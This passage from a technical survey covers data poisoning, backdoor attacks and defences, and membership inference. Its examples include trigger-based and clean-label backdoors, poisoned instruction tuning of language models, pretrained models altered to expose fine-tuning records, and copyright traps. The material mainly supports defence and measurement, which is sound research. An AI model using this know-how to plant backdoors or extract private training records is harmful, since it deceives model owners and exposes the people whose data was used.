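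Evidence that gradient clipping helps with wrong labels is mixed. According to *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), Menon and colleagues showed in 2020 that gradient clipping alone doesn't make neural networks robust to wrong labels. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that the clipped loss still lets outliers influence the gradient. Menon and colleagues proposed clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability instead. For cross-entropy, the size of this gradient is 1/p, where p is the predicted probability of the labeled class. With a cap of 2, an example with p at 0.01 has a gradient of size 0.02 on that class's score instead of 0.99, while examples with p above 0.5 are unaffected. Examples whose labels the model considers very unlikely therefore have almost no influence, as under the absolute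 loss on probabilities.

*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports more favourable results for training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the data, the method clipped those examples significantly more often than others. The model trained with clipping was more accurate than the one trained without it, but this advantage disappeared once half the training data was mislabelled. This kind of cap reduces the influence of wrong labels but doesn't remove it, so it can't protect a model when enough labels are wrong.

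### Private training

Differentially private training adds random noise to the clipped gradients, mainly to stop anyone from learning much about a single person's record from the model. For a minibatch of B examples, each step is

new w = w − α · (1/B) · [sum of clipped gradients + noise]

The noise is proportional to the clipping threshold. The privacy guarantee is that adding or removing one record changes the probability that training produces a model in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and requires more noise.

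Private training keeps a single poisoned example from changing the outcome much, but its guarantee weakens quickly as examples are added. For k examples, the limit on the factor by which an outcome's probability can change grows to about e^(kε). With ε at 1, the limit is 2.7 for one example and about 22,000 for ten, so the guarantee gives very little protection against coordinated changes. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier work in which private training gave limited protection when a small part of the data was poisoned, and less as the poisoned share grew.

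They tested how private training affects collective action on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, résumés and bank marketing records. Groups added a signal to their examples and gave them a chosen label, as in the experiments of Ben-Dov and colleagues. In all four data sets, groups had to be larger to achieve nearly complete success when privacy was stronger. This was also true when the clipping threshold stayed the same, so the noise must have contributed. The experiments therefore don't show how much effect clipping would have without noise.

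Strong privacy also made the developer's model less accurate. With the threshold at the median gradient length, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86 percent without privacy to 61 percent at ε = 15 and 44 percent at ε = 1. With a lower threshold, which also means less noise, accuracy was 73 percent at ε = 15 and 57 percent at ε = 1. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell much less, from 100 percent to 95 percent at ε = 1 with the median threshold. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't rely on privacy to prevent a group from having significant influence without making its own model uncompetitive.

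Private training may reduce the influence of rare honest examples more than that of common ones. If a model has an error of 0.9 on a rare kind of patient and 0.05 on a common kind, a threshold of 0.1 removes almost nine tenths of the rare patient's influence and none of the common patient's, assuming equal sensitivities. Noise then hides more of the rare patient's remaining influence, because few other examples move the model in the same direction. This may help explain earlier findings, also cited by Solanki and colleagues, that private training can lower accuracy for minority groups.

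Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found a similar drawback in EPIc, a defence that removes examples whose gradients are unlike the others. In one experiment, removing minority examples lowered accuracy on the worst-predicted group from 55 to 41 percent. They then combined the defence with methods that give errors extra weight. A defence strict enough to stop the attack removed so many minority examples that the extra weight no longer helped that group. Loosening it enough to keep those examples also left enough poison for the extra weight to make the attack succeed.

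## Poisoned examples that end training with low loss

A poisoned example can have high loss early in training and still be among the examples the model fits best by the end. This is common with backdoors, where many poisoned examples share one trigger and one label. The model easily learns to link the trigger to the label, and the loss on all of these examples then falls together. A defender who discards the highest-loss examples at that point will mostly remove unusual clean data.

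### Backdoors that the model learns early

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with nine backdoor attacks, one at a time, each poisoning 10 percent of the data. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and when the attacker poisoned more images. Li and colleagues consider this fast drop a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that is hard to learn would need more poisoned examples to work.

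Discarding the images with the lowest loss after a few passes is a poor defence. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks can succeed even if the defender misses only 50 or 100 of them. After more passes, many clean images have a low loss too. In a test with BadNets, the original 2017 backdoor attack, only 26 percent of the lowest-loss images after 20 passes were poisoned, compared with the 10 percent expected from choosing images at random.

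ABL, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images during the first 20 passes. Training lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61 percent for its label, and raises the loss when it is below 0.5. This keeps the loss on clean images from approaching zero, while the loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that many still end up below the threshold. ABL then isolates the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss. In the BadNets test, all of these were poisoned. Using the threshold also raised the poisoned share of the isolated images from 89 to 100 percent on traffic signs and from 21 to 100 percent on a subset of ImageNet.

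After more ordinary training, ABL spends the last 20 passes raising the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest. This weakens the backdoor as a whole, because the isolated images have the same trigger and label as the poisoned images that ABL didn't find. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73 to 7.69 percent, and accuracy on ordinary images didn't drop. In the least successful case, the attack success rate was still 30 percent.

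When Li and colleagues removed the isolated images and trained a new model on the rest, the BadNets attack still succeeded every time, because about 9 percent of the images were still poisoned. Isolating 20 percent of the data and retraining lowered the success rate to 11 percent. When 70 percent of the data was poisoned, two of the four attacks tested still succeeded 62 and 69 percent of the time against ABL itself.

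### Repeatedly keeping the lowest-loss half

Successors to ABL try to separate the data more accurately. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes some that adjust the split during training and others that gradually reduce the number of clean examples isolated by mistake.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) instead trains a model to be as good as possible at the backdoor and as bad as possible at everything else. Its method, HARVEY, first trains an ordinary model and keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss. If 10 percent of the data is poisoned and all of the poison is in this half, the poison's share doubles to 20 percent. HARVEY then trains a new model on that half and raises its loss on the other half. It scores the whole data set again with this model, marks the images the model fits well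 as suspects, and keeps the lowest-loss half of the suspects for the next round.

After 20 rounds, the model fits the poisoned images much better than most clean ones. It also fits many clean images of the target class well, so HARVEY uses the model from the first round to identify these clean images and return them to the training set. The final model trains on everything except the images still suspected of being poisoned.

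With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of six attacks was 0.85 percent with HARVEY and 11.23 percent with ABL. Accuracy on ordinary images was 93.56 percent with HARVEY, 88.49 percent with ABL and 93.73 percent with no defence. HARVEY found 99.7 percent of the poisoned images, though about a third of the images it discarded were clean.

HARVEY scores each image by a constant times 1 − p, where p is the probability of its label. This is the absolute loss on probabilities, and it ranks images in the same order as cross-entropy because both depend only on p. Unlike cross-entropy, it has a fixed range, so the defender can split the data at the midpoint, where p is 50 percent. Zhao and Wressnegger report that switching to cross-entropy with a threshold of 5 lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points. But that threshold marks every image with p above 0.7 percent as suspect,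 so most of the difference probably comes from the threshold.

Their comparison also included DBD, a defence that treats high loss as a sign of poisoning. DBD first learns features without using the labels, so that the model can't link the trigger to the target class. It then briefly trains a last layer with the labels and marks the half of the images with the highest loss as suspect. This half contained 85 percent of the poisoned images for BadNets, which uses wrong labels, but only 50 percent for a clean-label attack, which is no better than chance. This is probably because the content of clean-label images matches their labels. On three other attacks with wrong labels, DBD also did either little better than chance or worse than chance.

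An attacker who knows about HARVEY could try to divert it from the poison by adding other images that are easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this by adding many copies of one clean image. HARVEY then discarded more clean data, and accuracy fell to between 88 and 92 percent, but no attack succeeded more than 2.6 percent of the time. They didn't test poison designed to be learned slowly, which would challenge the method's main assumption more directly.

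### Backdoors that the model learns slowly

Some backdoors are harder to learn than clean data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that the loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In some BadNets experiments it fell more slowly, but the backdoor still worked. The suggested reason for the slower fall is that random cropping and other augmentation often disrupted the small trigger. ABL avoids this problem by not augmenting images while it isolates them.

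*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) found both patterns among seven attacks. One attack blends random noise into images. The model learned the poisoned images more slowly than clean ones when there were few of them, but faster when there were enough. The same trigger can therefore produce either high or low early loss, depending on how many examples contain it.

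In tests by Alex and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ABL did not lower the attacks' average success rate, which was 79 percent without a defence and 81 percent with ABL. ABL's developers had reported a rate of 7.69 percent with ABL. The attacks in the later tests poisoned only about 1 percent of the data on average, but this can't fully explain the difference, since ABL had also worked against six attacks at 1 percent in the original tests. The choice of loss floor may also matter. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best floor varied between attacks, and they used the best of six settings for ABL.

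Alex and colleagues propose BaDLoss, which looks for images with any unusual loss curve, whether the loss falls quickly or slowly. The defender adds 250 trusted images to the training data, trains for 30 passes, and records every image's loss after each pass. An image's score is the average distance between its loss curve and the 50 most similar curves of trusted images. The defender then discards the 40 percent of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

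On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss lowered the average attack success rate to 4 percent, but accuracy fell from 92 to 85 percent, largely because it discards so much data. On traffic signs, the attack success rate was still 33 percent. When all the attacks were present at once, the average success rate with BaDLoss was 8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on traffic signs, compared with 64 and 84 percent for the other defences.

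An attacker could still choose the trigger and the number of poisoned images so that the poisoned images' loss curves match those of clean data. Clean images from rare classes can also have unusual loss curves, which makes them more likely to be removed.

Clean data can also be learned quickly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a branch to the network that absorbs easily learned patterns, to keep the backdoor out of the main network. When only 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the branch also absorbed some useful clean patterns, because weak backdoors were harder to distinguish from them. The method still blocked the attacks, but accuracy on ordinary images was somewhat lower.

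### Handwritten zeros among frogs and airplanes

Low loss also makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour back to the poison that caused it. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with a deliberately easy test, in which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. A network trained only on the photographs classified new zeros almost at random. A network trained on both the photographs and the 150 zeros classified every new zero as an airplane, so the added zeros clearly determined the result.

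Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks on the combined data, then used influence functions, representer points and two versions of TracIn to find which training examples most influenced the classification of a new zero. None of the four methods consistently ranked the training zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest.

The main reason was the low loss on the zeros. During much of training and at the end, their median loss was several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs. All four methods scale an example's score by its prediction error, which is generally small when the loss is small. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this bias the low-loss penalty. It affects TracIn least, because the zeros had a higher loss than the photographs at some earlier checkpoints.

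The original version of TracIn scores an example only at the training steps that use it. During the third pass, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two nearly identical zeros could get very different scores depending on when the network trained on them. The checkpoint version evaluates every example at every saved checkpoint, which removes most of the effect of timing. The checkpoint version also did better in the test.

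### Early pull and group effects

These results are compatible with the argument that high-loss examples change a model most. The zeros had their main effect early, while the network still predicted their labels badly. Their loss then fell because they had changed the network, and each zero's loss stayed low because the other 149 also trained the network to predict that label.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose 150 poisoned examples share a pattern that no other example contains, and their score depends only on the weight of that pattern. The weight starts at zero, so each example begins with a probability of 50 percent for its label. Training lowers the average logistic loss in small steps until that probability is 99.99 percent. The table gives the loss on one of the 150 examples:

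| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 |
| Trained on all 150 examples | 0.000100 |
| Trained on the other 149 | 0.000101 |
| Trained on none of the 150 | 0.69 |

Leaving out one member of the group changes little, but leaving out all of them changes a lot, as with the two far points in the regression example. A low score for one zero can therefore be correct for that zero alone, but the defender can't tell from it what would happen without the whole attack.

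The weight gains half of its final value in the first 1 percent of training. Each example's error falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0001 at the end, so a method that uses only final gradients scales its estimate by an error 5,000 times smaller than the initial one. The loss also falls more slowly when the group is smaller. With 15 examples instead of 150, the weight would take about ten times as long to reach the same value. This fits the finding that the model learned the random-noise trigger faster when it was common than when it was rare.

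Clean examples can also help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that did not produce a backdoor on their own. The same examples reliably produced one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every training example shows the attacker's behaviour, the model can fit them all without using the trigger. If the model also sees clean examples that differ only in lacking the trigger and the behaviour, the trigger becomes the best way to tell the two kinds apart. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

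### Comparing gradients by direction

Hammoudeh and Lowd correct the low-loss penalty by dividing each gradient by its length, which they call renormalization. The score then depends on the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Suppose a training image of a zero has a gradient of length 0.0001 and a cosine of 0.9 with the gradient of a new image of a zero, while a training image of a frog has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.05. Multiplying length by cosine gives 0.00009 for the training zero and 0.05 for the frog, so the frog scores more than 500 times as high. If both training gradients had length 1, the zero would score 18 times as high as the frog.

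With renormalization, every method Hammoudeh and Lowd tested put only zeros in its top five. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. Renormalization raised this score by up to 25 times. The best method, GAS, renormalizes the checkpoint version of TracIn, which amounts to adding up cosines over training.

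A few layers can still dominate the comparison. In one backdoored network, the first and last layers held 0.04 percent of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a version that scales each layer separately.

The researchers tested the methods with and without scaled gradients on four published attacks. The scaled methods ranked the poison almost perfectly for a backdoor in speech recognition and for an attack on a language model in which only 50 of about 67,000 training texts were poisoned. They also found most of the poison in two attacks on image classifiers. Scaling the gradients discards some real information, but it helped on clean data too. On average, removing the examples that the scaled methods ranked highest caused at least as many errors on the chosen test image as removing those that the original methods ranked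 highest.

These searches start from an input the attacker has targeted, but the defender usually doesn't know which inputs are targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. They take the most suspicious input, remove its highly influential examples and retrain, repeating this until the model changes its answer. This stops the attack on that input by design, but only if the inputs the defender checks include one the attacker targeted.

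Poisoned examples can be hard to find when their gradients are small, but also when their gradients point in similar directions to those of clean examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 instructions and responses, with a trigger added to 5 percent of them. Gradient-based methods were consistently poor at finding the poisoned examples. The paper attributes this to the close similarity between clean and poisoned texts, not to low loss. If that is right, scaling the gradients wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. The paper's own method, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100 percent precision.

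### Clean-label poison in regions of high loss

Some successful poison works without a shared, easily learned trigger. In gradient matching, the attacker slightly changes correctly labelled images so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on a target image with the wrong label. To do this, the attacker adjusts the pixels until the average gradient of the poisoned images points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Each image gets its own faint changes, so the poisoned images needn't share a visible pattern.

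The attacker needs a small change in an image's pixels to cause a large change in its gradient, which is possible only where the loss surface is uneven. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, found that effective poisoned images sit in small regions of high loss, while slightly different versions of the same images have a lower loss. As training reduces this extra loss, the model learns the attacker's changes and the attack succeeds.

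Their defence, FRIENDS, adds noise to every training image to move poisoned images out of these regions. After five passes of training, it calculates the largest change to each image that hardly affects the model's prediction. It keeps this "friendly" noise fixed for the rest of training and adds fresh random noise at every step.

Gradient matching with 1 percent poison succeeded on 15 of 20 poisoned data sets without a defence and on none with FRIENDS, which combines friendly noise with random noise. FRIENDS lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.5 to 91.5 percent. One kind of random noise alone also stopped every attack, with 91.6 percent accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the friendly noise contributed. With two other kinds of random noise, adding friendly noise reduced the amount of random noise needed and raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

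Liu and colleagues also tested Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor that uses gradient matching and hides its trigger until the attack. FRIENDS lowered its success rate from 83 to 22 percent. ABL, which looks for low-loss examples, lowered it only to 67 percent and reduced accuracy to 81 percent. When the attacker accounted for the noise, the success rate against FRIENDS rose to about 31 percent, but the results varied too much to be sure the increase was real.

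FRIENDS was less effective when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. Two attacks that had always succeeded without it still worked 30 and 35 percent of the time, and the model's accuracy fell from 92 to 79 percent.

### What each loss measurement can detect

A poisoned example's loss depends on when the defender measures it and, as with Turner and colleagues' automobiles, on whether the trigger is present. The table lists the main measurements a defender could use:

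| Measurement | Poison it can expose | How a filter based on it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss early in training | Backdoors with a common, easily learned trigger | It misses triggers that are learned slowly and removes easy clean examples. Any poison left behind can keep the backdoor working. |
| High loss early in training | Wrong labels and slowly learned triggers | It misses strong backdoors and removes rare or difficult clean examples. |
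| Low loss after training | Large groups of examples that share a trigger | Many clean examples have a low loss by then too. |
| High loss after training | Isolated errors that the model hasn't memorised | It misses memorised errors and groups of poisoned examples that lower one another's loss. |
| High loss with the trigger removed | Backdoors, including those with correct labels | The defender has to know or reconstruct the trigger. Difficult clean examples also have a high loss. |
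| Higher loss than slightly altered copies of the same image | Clean-label poison made by gradient matching | An attacker may be able to find changes that still work after small alterations. |

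## Making chosen records leave a detectable trace

Loss can also show whether a particular record was in the training data. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find this out from a model's outputs. For example, if everyone in a data set has the same illness, learning that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. Authors and publishers use the same method to check whether a developer trained a model on their work.

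Some attackers and authors prepare the data or the model in advance so that a chosen record will be easier to detect later. They need to make the record's loss differ as much as possible between models trained with it and models trained without it, not just make the loss high or low. This difference is the record's influence on itself.

### Influence and detection

In the simplest test, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. This works badly, because a typical photograph of a cat has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange one may have a fairly high loss even after training. In stronger attacks, the attacker trains many shadow models on different random samples of similar data, with the record included in about half of the samples. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on the record is more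 like the losses of the shadow models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

In least squares, including a record multiplies its error d by 1 − v, where v is its leverage. Its squared error therefore falls from d² to (1 − v)² · d², a drop of about 2v · d² when the leverage is small. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out the average drop when the other records come from a normal distribution:

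average drop ≈ 2 · h · e² / (n − p)

Here e is the record's error under the true relationship, h measures how unusual its inputs are, n is the number of records and p is the number of inputs. Because the formula multiplies h by e², the easiest records to detect have both unusual inputs and a large error. The earlier regression line shows why both matter. Training on the far point at (10, 0) lowered its loss from 50 to 0.04, but a point at (0, 50) would have the same loss whether or not it was in the training data.

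For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues calculate a similar score from the last layer of a single trained model. This score identified the records most at risk better than training loss or gradient length did. In language models, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) found in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that memorization shows most clearly where the model still predicts the wrong token but gives the right one a higher probability than expected. This is probably because tokens the model would have predicted correctly anyway leave little room for improvement.

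### Why models memorize rare examples

Large networks often classify nearly all their training examples correctly, including those that are mislabelled or look nothing like the rest of their class. Feldman explained why this can be useful in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Feldman measures memorization by self-influence, which here means how much training on an example raises the probability that the model gives that example's label.

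Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so a data set contains many examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. Suppose only one of 50,000 training images shows a rare bird from below. Memorizing its label will help classify similar images if they make up 1 in 50,000 of all images, but will hardly ever help if they make up one in a billion. A single example isn't enough to determine which is the case, so an algorithm must memorize both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

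In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subgroups, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup. An algorithm that didn't fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15 percent. The argument doesn't apply to a mislabelled example from a common subgroup, because the other examples show what its label should be.

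Feldman and Zhang tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet. About 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The highly memorized images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts. For each of 1,298 test images, exactly one memorized training image had a large effect on whether the network classified the test image correctly, and in most of these pairs the two images looked alike.

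According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later work on language supports the theory, but it is unclear how well some of the theoretical results apply to typical data sets. Memorization can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

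### Turning an ordinary record into an outlier

Rare and badly predicted records are the easiest to detect, but an attacker may be interested in an ordinary one. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) made such records easier to detect by adding mislabelled copies of them to the training data. Correctly labelled copies would make a record harder to detect, because the model would memorize it from the copies and the original would make less difference.

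Mislabelled copies can help an attacker tell whether a target record is in the training data. For example, a classifier might take a majority vote among the three training examples nearest to its input. The attacker adds one correctly labelled copy of the target, one mislabelled copy, and a slightly different mislabelled example. If the original record is also in the data, the three examples nearest to the target are the original and its two copies, so the correct label wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the nearest three are the attacker's additions, so the wrong label wins by two to one.

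In a neural network, including the original makes a less clear-cut difference. Suppose a network could set its prediction for one image without affecting any others. With eight mislabelled copies and the correctly labelled original, the total loss would be lowest when the network gave the correct label a probability of 1/9. Without the original, it would be lowest at a probability of 0. If there were no mislabelled copies, similar images would push the probability close to 1 with or without the original.

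Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. For one picture of a ship, the networks gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98 percent whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, that probability was 0.4 to 28.5 percent for networks trained on the original and at most 2.4 percent for the others.

The test used 250 randomly chosen target images and networks trained on about 25,000 images each. On CIFAR-10, the attack without poison detected 7 percent of the targets that were in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent (one false detection per 1,000 images that weren't in the data). With eight mislabelled copies of each target, it detected 59 percent. On CIFAR-100, the detection rate rose from 22 to 69 percent. Poisoning also lowered the false-positive rate needed to detect half the CIFAR-10 targets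 from 24 percent to 0.05 percent.

Four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1 to 43 percent for the 5 percent of images that were hardest to detect, but hardly changed it for the easiest 5 percent, where it was already 73 percent. All the copies of a target need the same wrong label. When each of the four copies had a different wrong label, the attack did worse than with no poison, because the network learned to spread its probability over many classes, and training on the original as well changed this only slightly.

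The attack also works on text. Tramèr and colleagues added 64 poisoned sentences to a language model's training data, which reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

Limiting each example's loss removed most of the gain. When Tramèr and colleagues scaled down any loss above 1, a single mislabelled copy still helped the attack, but more copies made it worse at low false-positive rates. The attack relies on the original's high loss, which gives it a strong pull against the copies. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, the original has a loss of 4.6 and a pull of 0.99, and scaling the loss down to 1 cuts the pull to about 0.2. The mislabelled copies keep their full pull because the network predicts their labels well by then, so their loss is already below 1.

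This limit barely affected the attack without poison. A much lower limit of 0.001 reduced that attack nearly to chance, but mislabelled copies again tripled the detection rate. The model's accuracy also fell from 91 to 87 percent.

Mislabelled copies can also lower the model's accuracy enough for its owner to notice. With up to 4,000 of them for the 250 targets, accuracy fell from 92 to 88 percent. In *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether a backdoor could make records detectable less conspicuously. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.60 without poison, at least 0.92 with mislabelled copies, and at most 0.57 with any of the four backdoors they tested.

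A backdoor fails here because the network can fit the poisoned examples by using the trigger, so its predictions on the untouched target need not change. Goto and colleagues also found that mislabelled copies made the targets outliers in the networks' internal activations, while the backdoors left them among the ordinary examples. The study was small, and two of the four backdoored networks had poor accuracy on ordinary images, so their results are less informative.

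### Altering the pretrained model

Attackers often can't add records to a private data set. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who instead publishes an altered pretrained model and waits for a victim to fine-tune it. The attacker already has a list of records and wants to know which of them the victim used.

For CLIP, a model that links images and text, Wen and colleagues trained the weights to minimize

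α · (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) · (average loss on the target records)

The first term keeps the model useful, and the second raises the loss on the targets. Fine-tuning then greatly lowers the loss on targets in the victim's data, but lowers it much less on the other targets.

This worked less well for language models, possibly because it is harder to give them such a high loss. Wen and colleagues therefore changed the minus sign to a plus and made the model memorize the targets in advance. Fine-tuning strengthens the memory of targets in the victim's data, while the model gradually forgets the others and their loss rises. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

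| Model and fine-tuning data | Targets' loss before fine-tuning | Ordinary pretrained model | Altered pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | Raised | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | Raised | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | Raised | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, text with invented personal details | Lowered | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo, text with more complex personal records | Lowered | 4.9% | 87.4% |
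| ClinicalBERT, medical notes with invented patients | Lowered | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Both methods make a record detectable because training with it leads to a different loss than training without it. A high starting loss doesn't explain the effect, since the larger gains came from lowering the loss. The language experiments may overstate the danger to a record that appears only once, because each personal record in the GPT-Neo tests appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data.

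The alterations were hard to notice because the CLIP models' accuracy after fine-tuning fell by at most about 1 percentage point, and the language models' loss on ordinary text didn't rise. The detection rate varied with the victim's training method. On the more complex personal records, it was 33 percent with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and 5 percent with a version of LoRA that stores the model at 4-bit precision.

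Wen and colleagues also detected 66 percent of similar records they hadn't targeted. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker therefore doesn't always have to know the targets in advance.

### Traps in published text

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so that they could recognize copies. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tests the same idea on books. A trap is text that the model should memorize, so that the owner can later detect that the model was trained on it, whereas the protective noise that owners add to images is meant to stop a model from learning.

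They worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Two existing tests on books without traps had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, hardly better than chance. Another language model then generated the traps, and the researchers inserted each at random places in one book. They compared the trained model's loss on these traps with its loss on similar sequences that they had kept out of the data, dividing each loss by that of a reference model to allow for text that is simply hard to predict. The table gives the AUC:

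| Length of trap | Once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even a 50-token trap repeated 100 times was practically undetectable. Repeating a real 50-token excerpt from the book 100 times worked no better, so the traps didn't fail because they looked out of place. The longest, most repeated traps were detectable with an AUC of 0.75, which is weak evidence about any single book. Those traps, 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times, also took up 100,000 tokens, about the average length of the books in the experiment. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the method would suit online publishers better, since they can spread traps over many articles in text that crawlers collect but readers don't see.

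Surprising traps were easier to detect. Among 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the lowest-perplexity traps to about 0.8 for the highest. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 100 means a loss of 4.6. Meeus and colleagues had expected this because surprising text should have larger gradients, but a token's gradient hardly grows once its probability is below 0.1. It may matter more that surprising traps have more loss to remove. Memorizing a trap with a loss of 4.6 can lower its loss twice as far as memorizing one with a loss of 2.3.

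### Getting past deduplication and filters

Repetition and high perplexity make traps detectable, but also easy to remove. Developers often remove repeated text to save computation and improve their models, and a common method deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that has already appeared. That method would reduce 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap to about one, and with one copy the AUC was only 0.55.

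Meeus and colleagues reply that developers remove duplicate documents more often than duplicate passages, because removing passages takes a lot of computation. They also found that the quality and perplexity filters developers used didn't affect their traps. But a developer who wanted to remove traps could use stricter filters.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) dealt with deduplication by making the copies slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a 100-token trap, and replaced a few tokens in every copy but the first. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies, 0.87 with four tokens replaced and 0.68 with 32 replaced. It was 0.59 with a single copy, so the altered copies helped the model memorize the original. Four evenly spaced replacements per copy were enough to avoid shared runs of 50 tokens.

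These AUCs are higher than those for CroissantLLM's original training run, despite far fewer repetitions. This is because the traps made up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data and the model saw them shortly before the test. The AUCs are therefore useful for comparing altered copies with exact ones, but not for estimating how many copies a publisher would need. The results also weaken the case for deduplication as a privacy measure. In The Pile, a large collection of training text, almost 30 percent of the repeated passages Shilov and colleagues examined also had a near-copy that differed by at most four tokens.

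In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented facts, such as that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. To avoid repeated wording, they had a language model write many different documents about these facts. They tested whether a suspect model had learned the facts by comparing its loss on the planted statement with its loss on 1,000 versions that named other countries and ingredients.

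The documents read like ordinary text, so neither their loss nor their wording stands out. Cui and colleagues built a filter that measures how often each short phrase occurs and how high its loss is under a public model. It easily picked out random strings of characters and repeated template text, but not the invented facts. Before training, a model should be no more likely to name Argentina than France as the home of Heritage Pie. If it is much more likely to name Argentina afterwards, the planted text is probably the reason, even though that text never had an unusually high loss.

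Cui and colleagues continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 planted documents. After this training, the loss on the planted fact was 5.4 standard deviations below the average for the alternatives. After further training on questions and answers, it was 4.6 below. The model also named the planted details in 76.5 percent of its answers, so an owner could run the test without access to the model's probabilities. The planted documents made up roughly 0.5 percent of the added training data, a far larger share than one publisher could expect in a full pretraining run. In smaller experiments, the signal weakened as the amount of other data grew.

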